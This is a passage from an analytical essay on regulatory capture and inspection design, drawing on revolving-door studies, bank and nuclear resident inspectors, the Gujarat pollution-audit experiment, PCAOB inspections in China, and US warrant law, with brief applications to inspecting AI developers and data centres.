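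- Examiners who later left favoured firms near the university they had attended before joining the patent office. Examiners who stayed did not.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which is a sign of lower quality. If those firms had simply submitted better work, the opposite would be more likely.

This is good evidence of favours, though it doesn't show that anyone made a bargain. An examiner may just avoid annoying a firm she would like to work for. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend banning such moves. A ban might deter talented people from joining the patent office.

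### Newer studies and the reasons they disagree

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, detected officials' interest in outside jobs while they were still in government. For a year after leaving, senior US officials may not contact their old agency on behalf of others. The restriction applies only to people whose basic pay had reached a fixed threshold. In the records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021, staff pay at 35 agencies clustered just below that threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 31 percent of staff at those agencies responded to the threshold, and accepted an average pay cut of $11,000 to stay under it. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its staff's pay clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

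Agencies with this clustering imposed 51 percent fewer paperwork regulations than other agencies, and ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) adds that the officials involved pursued fewer enforcement actions. The pay data are much stronger evidence that officials value outside jobs than that those jobs make them lenient. Agencies differ in many ways besides their staff's career plans, and an agency that requires less paperwork may just have removed useless forms.

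Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, found that federal prosecutors who later entered private practice were more lenient towards corporate defendants than prosecutors who stayed. The pattern was clearest when a large law firm was involved. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, found that senior regulators seemed to build their reputations through active regulation and enforcement, which is closer to the SEC result.

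Regulators also hire officials from industry. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that these officials favour their former employers at first, but less as time passes. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private firms and other SEC lawyers.

Some of the disagreement reflects how visible the decisions are. A patent examiner usually decides without an opponent present, and a busy supervisor signs off. An SEC trial lawyer works in front of a judge, opposing lawyers and sometimes reporters, so leniency is riskier and skill is easier to show. The level of detail in the data also matters. If a bank examiner favours the one bank she hopes to join and is strict with nine others, a statewide average will make her look strict. Tabakovic and Wollmann could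 detect such favouritism among patent examiners because they matched each examiner to a particular future employer.

The difference between SEC lawyers and federal prosecutors is harder to explain, because both join law firms that defend companies. Miller and Curry argue that corporate prosecutions leave a lot of room for negotiation, so a prosecutor may gain more from seeming reasonable than tough. But 93 percent of the SEC cases also ended in settlements.

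CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the revolving door can be more or less desirable depending on the agency, which fits these results. Favours seem most likely where one official makes a decision that few people notice and an identifiable employer benefits. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas considered the research inconclusive even for SEC enforcement staff. ProMarket reports that none of the SEC enforcement lawyers it identified in 2015 left to represent shareholders in traditional lawsuits against companies, which may indicate cultural capture.

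### Examiners inside banks

A resident inspector, posted permanently inside a regulated firm by the government, can become close to it without wanting a job there. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the Columbia finance professor David Beim why the bank's supervisors had failed to act on the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report described staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors and who weakened findings until everyone could agree on them. He found that examiners posted at banks deferred to the bankers, partly because they relied on them for information. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks.

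Beim relied on interviews after a disaster, when people had reason to blame the culture around them, but Carmen Segarra made her recordings during an ordinary working period. The New York Fed hired Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 and assigned her to the team at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor called a Goldman transaction "legal but shady". He and his colleagues then raised their concerns with Goldman only mildly, and the deal went ahead.

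Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed said it dismissed her for poor performance, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. Listeners can judge the deference in the published recordings for themselves, but journalists chose those passages from one team's conversations over a few months, so the recordings can't show how common such deference was.

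In 2013 another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published a review by outside experts, including supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore. The experts worried that examiners based in a bank might lose their objectivity. The OCC later decided to move resident examiners at large banks into its own offices. This would reduce daily contact with bank staff, but it would also mean fewer of the informal conversations in which examiners hear about problems early.

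Keeping examiners at a distance from a bank can't help when they already have the information and fail to use it. A 2017 review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) found that its examiners at Wells Fargo had learned in 2010 of 700 internal complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales incentives. The examiners did not investigate why there were so many. Wells Fargo staff had opened accounts that customers had not requested, and the OCC did not fine the bank until 2016.

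Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, found that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had acted too slowly on those they found. In 2021, they had identified serious problems with its plans for a cash shortage. When the bank failed, it had 31 outstanding supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished doing so.

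Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, the bank's federal supervisor, though such directors have no role in supervision. Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve attributed the supervisory failures to weaker rules and a policy of reducing the burden on banks, not to favours. Staff said they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. Barr favoured stricter regulation, so he had an interest in this explanation, and his predecessor, Randal Quarles, rejected it. The Government Accountability Office separately found that regulators had identified the risks but had not acted forcefully enough.

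### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Each plant has usually had at least two. The plant's owner must give them office space and the same unescorted access as regular employees. Employees may not warn each other that an inspector is coming, which makes problems harder to hide.

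The NRC also tries to limit how close inspectors get to the industry. Under its long-standing rule, a resident inspector normally stays at one plant for no more than seven years, which is enough time to learn a complicated plant well but also to make friends there. Inspectors may not own shares in companies that run nuclear plants, and specialists from regional offices carry out additional inspections. The effect of the seven-year rule is hard to measure because the NRC applied it nationwide, leaving no comparable group of plants without it.

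The programme failed badly at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Two years earlier, resident inspectors had access to a company report about acid deposits on the lid but did not pursue it. The plant's owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

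NRC staff had also suspected cracks in the lid's fittings and had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did this largely to spare the owner expense, and that managers had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger. The NRC's chairman disputed the report. On the inspector general's account, replacing the inspectors at the plant would not have changed the outcome, because managers elsewhere had decided to wait.

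The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other plants, who know what good work looks like and where people cut corners. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives, who don't want to do worse than their peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades.

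INPO keeps its plant reports from the public so that employees will speak frankly, though NRC staff may read them. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold other safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Confidentiality may well produce better information, but people who live near a plant can't tell whether INPO found a problem or how long the owner took to fix it. American plants have run more reliably since the 1980s, but new owners, better equipment and NRC oversight could also explain the improvement.

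Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the limits of INPO's influence at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had diagnosed the plant's management problems better than the NRC had, and had criticised them for years. The owner did not act on the criticism until 1987, when the NRC shut the plant because operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO and the heads of other power companies then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

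### Rotation, outside review and the power to act

Rotating inspectors within an agency limits personal loyalty, but the replacement usually has the same managers and needs the same amount of proof. Rotation between agencies can reveal more, because two sets of officials judge the same firm and their disagreements are recorded. It can also weaken supervision. Before the 1994 law, federal and state examiners inspected many state-chartered banks together. When the examiners began to take turns, the stricter supervisor came only half as often. Agarwal and colleagues found that these banks then received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks outside the scheme.

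An agency could keep its resident inspectors and send a second team, without warning, to a random sample of sites each year. If the second team regularly found serious faults that the residents had missed or excused, the agency would know about the problem before an accident. The second team would need to report to someone other than the residents' managers and have the right to publish its findings. The New York Fed did not publish Beim's report, which became public only because a commission investigating the financial crisis released it.

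Inspectors also need a way to force a decision. The AI developer Anthropic has compared outside evaluators working inside its offices to bank examiners, who belong to agencies that can impose binding orders. At Silicon Valley Bank this power did little good because supervisors were slow to use it. It would help to set a deadline after which an unresolved warning automatically led to a penalty, unless a senior official explained in writing why it should not. But an automatic rule can fail if it is triggered by the wrong measure. American law already requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below a set level, but Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above that level until its final days.

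## Experiments and natural experiments on auditors

The bank rotation study could compare strict and lenient examiners because lawmakers had made them take turns for unrelated reasons. Economists call this a natural experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers ran a deliberate experiment. They persuaded the pollution regulator to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors at a random half of several hundred factories, then measured what the auditors reported and what the factories emitted.

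### Auditors paid by the factory

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that was strict on paper. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were failing and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the smoke and waste water, and sends the report to the plant and the board. Audit teams need technical degrees and must renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

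However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. This is also normal in financial accounting, and in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Auditors could lose a client by reporting a violation, and could expect more work if they were known to be lenient. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some of the readings. The board, the auditors and the plants told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable. Industry had asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board didn't act on them, but the court refused.

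To find out how unreliable the reports were, the researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met it, and they put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The engineers found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

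The auditors had made up many of their numbers. Their readings bunched just below the limit, while the engineers' readings did not. Bunching alone would not prove fraud, since cleaning smoke costs money and plants might do just enough to comply. Regulatory capture could also produce the pattern, if officials had set the limit where most plants could barely meet it. But in both cases the engineers' readings would have bunched too. The auditors also reported too few very clean plants, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a barely legal figure than to measure and document a very low one. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings were false reports of compliance.

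### The Gujarat reform

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The 233 plants in the treatment group got a new audit system with four elements, and the other 240 kept the old one.

| Element | What changed | Why it might fail alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | The researchers, and not the plant, picked the auditor | A low fee might still not cover the cost of measuring |
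| Fixed pay from a central pool | Auditors got 45,000 rupees whatever they reported | Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor |
| Re-measurement | Engineers repeated a random 20 percent of readings, without warning and typically about ten days later | A reputation for leniency would still attract clients |
| Bonus for accuracy, from the second year | Pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers' | Nobody can judge accuracy without re-measurement |

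The engineers came from colleges that were not allowed to audit these plants, so they had no clients to win among them.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, but some misreporting continued. Auditors in the treatment group still reported 39 percent of plants as falling in the suspicious band just under the particle limit, while the engineers found 14 percent there.

The improvement came from firms changing their reports when their incentives changed, not from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one.

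About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at the plants directly. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For biochemical oxygen demand, one of the water measures, the engineers' readings averaged 191 milligrams per litre among plants whose waste water got no further treatment, more than six times the limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations on that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the limit.

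Yet the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Plants slightly over a limit had little to fear from an honest report, since the board seldom penalized them severely. Those that exceeded a limit by less than half got a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit.

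The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result because it depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings cuts the estimated effect by about half. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and their other samples were also dirty.

The reform also depended on a regulator that was willing to act. In the year before the trial, it had penalized about a tenth of the plants by cutting off their power or water at least once. If an agency ignores the reports it receives, better auditing might make the reports more accurate without reducing pollution. A captured agency would probably not have agreed to the trial, so the results apply to agencies that want to know what the firms they regulate are doing.

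### Why the elements can't be separated

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each element on a separate group of plants, and the elements also depend on one another, as the table shows.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that travelling to a plant and taking proper samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the work. An auditor on a flat fee of 45,000 rupees could have invented the readings and kept that saving, so higher pay alone gave no reason to be honest. On these average figures, even the bonus was too small to offset the saving, because the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees. Auditors who did the work were probably also worried about losing their certificates or their place in the scheme, although some may have preferred to do the job properly once the fee covered it.

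The timing of the changes gives some clues about the effects of individual elements. Auditors in the treatment group reported higher pollution from the first season, before any bonus existed, so the other three elements seem to have had some effect. Their reported readings then declined over the first year, which may be because plants were getting cleaner, auditors were becoming less strict, or both. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar rise in the control group. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers introduced it for everyone in the treatment group at once, so other changes at the turn of the year could have contributed.

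Late in the trial, the researchers also re-measured some plants under the old system. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked this way reported more accurately at other plants under the old system, which is tentative evidence that the risk of re-measurement improves accuracy even when the client still pays the auditor.

A reform that copies only one of the four elements, such as a change in who pays AI auditors, may therefore not produce the same results. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the full package cost around $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, because engineers and auditors could eventually start to collude.

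The reform may need to be adapted for other industries. A financial auditor can take a long time to learn a large company's books, so yearly random assignment would waste much of that knowledge, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments. They also acknowledge that a few large audit firms with valuable reputations may have more reason to be accurate than Gujarat's many small ones. However, they cite less reassuring evidence from credit rating. In one comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, the ratings from the agency paid by the companies differed more from those of the agency paid by investors when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

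### More inspections of the same plants

The pollution board's own inspectors took part in a second trial that ran alongside the first. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) had the board double its rate of inspection at a random group of plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as others both to be inspected and to be cited for violating a pollution standard. But compliance rose only slightly, and the board was no more likely to find extreme polluters.

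The extra visits did little because the inspectors had already been choosing well. When they decided where to go, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Using a model based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. Random inspections were also less of a threat to plants. In the 2014 version, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

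Suppose five of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the board can make 50 visits. If it picks plants at random, only two or three of those visits will be to extreme polluters. Inspectors who already suspect the right five can visit each of them ten times.

Theories of capture usually treat an inspector's discretion as a danger, because he can use it to spare a friend. In Gujarat, taking it away would mostly have helped the worst polluters. But the inspectors' knowledge was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. That fits the audit trial, where more accurate reports led the dirtiest plants to clean up without any increase in inspections. (The pollution results from that trial exclude the plants that got extra inspections.)

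Even a few random visits give an unbiased picture of the industry and can reveal whether the regular inspectors are avoiding certain plants. A second team sent to sites with resident inspectors can provide a similar check.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

An audit can also move misconduct to places the auditor does not examine. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. The government normally audited about 4 percent of such projects. For a random group of villages, it raised the rate to 100 percent and told the officials in charge in advance that auditors would come. Independent engineers then estimated what each road should have cost. Olken measured missing money as the difference between the official accounts and the engineers' estimate.

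The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, or $8 for every $100 in the accounts. This more than justified the cost of the audits. But officials in the audited villages also gave more of the construction jobs to their relatives. An auditor can compare invoices for gravel with the depth of the road, but can't easily tell a relative from any other labourer. Officials kept some of their gains in a form that was harder to detect, so the fall in missing money somewhat overstates the improvement in their conduct.

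Olken also tested monitoring by villagers, which had little effect on average. In the working-paper version, Olken reports that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three quarters of spending. A worker notices when his own pay is short, but thin gravel harms everyone in the village only a little, and each person can leave it to somebody else to complain.

This supports the objection that fire-alarm oversight detects only the harms people notice. The villagers could attend and ask questions, but they would have needed an engineer to tell them what was under the road. The result counts less clearly against tripartism, because Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public money for technical advice.

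### Countries that kept American inspectors out

Plants in Gujarat and villages in Indonesia had to let auditors in. In accounting, some governments have refused to let an American regulator inspect audit firms in their countries, so researchers can compare auditors who face inspection with auditors who do similar work without it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the regulator, the non-profit Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US exchanges and can fine them or bar them from this work. The companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The American system therefore checks auditors' work, as Gujarat's re-measurement did,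 but does not assign auditors randomly or pay them from a central pool.

Hundreds of foreign companies sell shares in the United States, and their auditors are subject to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). But several foreign jurisdictions refused to let the inspectors in (Song 2012, *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality*). Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, and found that the auditors open to inspection provided higher-quality audits.

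The comparison has two weaknesses. Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they infer it from signs such as how often auditors warn that a client may fail, or how much a client seems to have adjusted its reported profits. The countries whose governments refused inspections may also differ from the others in ways that affect accounting, such as how easily investors can sue. A difference between the two groups of auditors is therefore weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

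Later studies reduce the second problem by looking at what happens when inspectors arrive. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, examined companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used an auditor registered with the PCAOB. The board had no authority over these companies' audits, but the audits improved after it first inspected the auditor, and the improvement went beyond any effect of knowing that an inspection might come. American rules for companies are unlikely to explain this, since they did not apply to these companies. More likely, the inspected auditors changed how they worked for all their clients.

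In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff studies the same kind of company and matches each group with similar companies as controls. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* summarises earlier studies in which international inspections increased investors' confidence in companies' financial reports.

The Gujarat experiment left open whether checking auditors helps when their clients still pay them. These results suggest that it does in accounting. But a small environmental auditor in Surat has less to lose than an audit firm registered with the PCAOB, which risks losing access to the American market and often has an international reputation to protect. The accounting studies also can't show how much better the audits would be if someone else paid.

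### The 2020 Act and the agreement with China

China was the most important country to refuse. Its authorities restricted foreign access to audit working papers, the records of what an auditor checked and found, while Chinese companies raised large sums from American investors. For years the PCAOB could ask for access but had no good way to penalize China for refusing. It could have barred the Chinese audit firms, but that would have left hundreds of companies without an acceptable auditor.

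In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. In 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which started the three-year count. Congress shortened the period to two years at the end of 2022.

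The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said that it covered working papers, audit staff and any other information the board needed, at any firm it chose, "with no loopholes and no exceptions", according to Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’*. Of the five parts of access, China had conceded records, interviews and the choice of targets. The choice of targets matters because a host that picks the files can withhold the bad ones.

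Inspectors arrived in Hong Kong the next month. About 200 companies faced delisting if the inspections failed, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. In December the board announced that it had received complete access and withdrew its 2021 determinations. It said that only the leverage Congress had created made the access possible, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*.

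The timing supports that explanation, since a long refusal ended within two years of the Act. But this is one case with no comparison group, and a regulator has reason to flatter the legislature that oversees it. Chinese leaders may also have wanted to reassure foreign investors regardless of the Act. Still, unlike earlier requests, the threat meant that refusing would hurt Chinese companies that could complain to their own government.

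In May 2023 the PCAOB published its first reports on the firms newly opened to inspection, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. Inspectors had examined eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven. Such a deficiency means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, so the company's accounts may still have been correct. The rate also doesn't represent all Chinese audits, because the board tends to pick riskier audits for inspection, much as Gujarat's inspectors picked dirtier plants. But before the agreement, the PCAOB could not have found any of these deficiencies. In 2024 the board also penalised three KPMG China partners, according to a headline linked from Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

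### Access in 2026

American officials now doubt whether access is as complete as the agreement promised. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China may be "gaming" the deal (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The PCAOB had not announced a loss of access by late October. If it did, the two-year count toward a trading ban would restart.

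Demetrios Logothetis, whom the SEC appointed chair of the PCAOB in January, spent four days in China in October. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). It was the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement took effect. The visit suggests that both governments want to keep the arrangement, but it provides little evidence about access to embarrassing files, because the hosts knew he was coming. Caixin reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China.

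The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Most of the money comes from a fee on public companies and brokers, and that fee fell by 18.4 percent. Atkins described the fee as effectively a tax and said the smaller budget did not detract from the board's mission. Part of the saving came from cutting the chair's pay by about half and other members' pay by 42 percent, so inspections need not shrink as much as the budget. But the SEC can lower the fee each year, so the fee does not protect the board from annual budget politics as a fixed levy would.

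Logothetis also plans to focus inspections less on individual audit files and more on the systems that audit firms use to control their own quality, according to Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. On November 2 the SEC approved changes to the rule that requires firms to design such systems and report on them every year. A good quality system could improve thousands of audits that inspectors would never have time to check. But an inspector can tell whether the system works only by checking some of the audits done under it. Gujarat's auditors had qualification rules, renewable certificates and limits on how long they could serve a client, yet the engineers discovered the invented readings only by measuring the pollution again.

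## Legal rights to enter, read and publish

Plants in Gujarat had to let the auditors in, but the owner of an American factory can turn away a government safety inspector until the inspector gets a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and since 1967 the Supreme Court has applied it to routine inspections of businesses. How easily an official gets in depends on the industry and on how carefully the legislature wrote the inspection law. Separate laws govern who else may read the official's findings and who may publish them.

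### Warrants for safety inspectors

On September 11, 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector walked into Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, and when the inspector had none, refused to let him into the area where employees worked. The statute let inspectors enter "without delay" and did not mention warrants. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to three, that the statute was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed inspections without a warrant.

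The ruling placed only a limited burden on inspectors. They can get a warrant without evidence that the firm has broken a rule, by showing a judge that they chose it under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry across an area. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced. The Court expected most owners to consent anyway, though it admitted that its ruling might encourage more of them to refuse. A Justice Department brief describes a later case in which a federal court in Texas upheld a warrant to inspect Mosher Steel because the agency had selected the company at random under a neutral plan.

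Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, objected that the Constitution requires probable cause for every warrant and that the majority had created a warrant without that requirement. He would have allowed the inspections without warrants. The majority's warrant makes the agency explain its choice of target to someone outside the agency, which is awkward for an inspector who wants to harass a firm. The protection still seems thin, because the agency needs no evidence against the firm. It also does not stop an inspector from skipping visits to friends' firms, since only an inspection requires a warrant.

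The rule also makes it harder for inspectors to act on a hunch, as Gujarat's pollution inspectors did successfully. American safety inspectors can still concentrate on dangerous industries, and a worker's complaint can justify a visit to a particular firm. But an inspector with only a hunch about a factory needs the owner's consent.

The U.S. Supreme Court said that a government inspector without a warrant or consent "stands in no better position than a member of the public". An independent auditor can't apply for a warrant, so she is always in that position unless a contract or statute gives her more rights. The firm's employees are better placed because they may report whatever they see at work, and the government may use it.

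### Closely regulated industries

Firms in some industries can't insist on a warrant. In 1982 five plain-clothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the vehicles and parts in the yard. He had neither. They copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer, and found that some were stolen. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search by six votes to three. The owner of a business in a "closely regulated" industry expects less privacy, the majority reasoned, so the government may inspect without a warrant if it meets three conditions:

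1. **It has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.** Owners had reported more than 130,000 cars stolen in New York in 1976, and junkyards were the main market for stolen vehicles and parts.
2. **The regulation needs inspections without warrants in order to work.** Stolen parts pass through a yard quickly, so the police needed surprise.
3. **The statute does the work of a warrant.** It must tell owners to expect inspections and what they will cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope. New York allowed visits only during business hours, and only to look at the required records and the vehicles and parts they covered.

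Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that New York hardly regulated junkyards, since an owner only had to register, pay a fee, keep a record and allow inspections. The city had similar rules for bowling alleys, laundries and locksmiths, so he thought few businesses would fall outside the "closely regulated" category. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision settled only the federal constitutional question, and in 1992 New York's highest court rejected the warrant exception under the state constitution.

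The exception has narrowed since. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) struck down the requirement to show the records by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority thought this "precompliance review" would rarely cause delay. An officer can fill in a simple form, an administrative subpoena, without showing any suspicion. If the owner objects, a judge or similar official decides, and an officer who reasonably fears tampering can guard the records in the meantime. Justice Antonin Scalia thought this unworkable in a city with about 2,000 hotels.

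The majority noted that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels are not inherently dangerous, although criminals can misuse them. The law professor Rory Little thought the Court had restricted its earlier doctrine (*An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*).

To see how the test might work in a new industry, suppose Congress lets federal inspectors enter any data centre with more than 10,000 AI chips, at any time and without a warrant, to count the chips and read any record of what they have computed. An inspector arrives and the manager refuses to let her in.

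| Question | The manager's best argument | The inspector's best argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the industry closely regulated? | Most data centres do ordinary work for customers and are no more dangerous than hotels | The Court has said that a new and hazardous industry, such as nuclear power, need not wait for a long history of regulation |
| Is there a substantial interest? | Little to say | Some AI systems could help people carry out serious attacks |
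| Are visits without warrants necessary? | A judge could issue a warrant without notice, and an officer could guard the logs | Staff can delete a log in seconds, before anyone can guard it |
| Does the statute do the work of a warrant? | "At any time" and "any record" set no limits | Little to say |

The manager would probably win. Congress could improve the inspector's chances by covering only sites that train the most dangerous systems, licensing them under detailed safety rules, fixing the number of visits a year, and listing the logs that inspectors may read. The first question would still be doubtful, because the Court has not added an industry to its list since junkyards.

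But the inspector could show a judge that she had picked the site under a neutral plan, and might return that afternoon with a warrant for the chips and for specified logs. It would be harder to know which logs to ask for. In *Barlow's*, the Court stressed the need to define a search carefully when it involves documents, and an inspector who has never seen a company's systems may describe the wrong logs.

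### Congress's auditors

When an agency does not use its powers, an overseer needs the agency's files to find out why. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a statutory right to such files. If an agency refuses, GAO's head, the Comptroller General, writes to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to answer. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the president and Congress, and can sue after another 20 days. The president or the budget director can block the suit by certifying that the records concern foreign intelligence, or that they are internal deliberations or law enforcement files whose release would substantially impair the government's work.

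The right failed in its first real test. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a task force on energy policy, and GAO asked whom the task force had met. Cheney refused to say, and the Comptroller General, David Walker, sued him. In December 2002 a federal judge dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* because Walker had suffered no personal injury, which the Constitution requires of anyone who sues in federal court. The judge also noted that neither house of Congress had authorised the suit and that no committee had issued a subpoena for the records. Walker did not appeal.

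Carpenter and Moss require evidence of intent, and a list of an industry's meetings with policymakers is an obvious place to start looking for it. In 2007, two years after Congress passed a major energy law, the *Washington Post* obtained a list of the task force's meetings and reported that most of the groups it had met early on came from energy-producing industries.

In 2017 Congress confirmed by statute that GAO may sue for records. A court may still dismiss such a suit, because Congress can't waive the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show an injury. GAO's most effective support probably comes from a committee chair who is willing to issue a subpoena or cut an agency's budget. But when the president's party controls Congress, the chair may not want to embarrass the administration, and GAO then has to rely mostly on the agency's goodwill.

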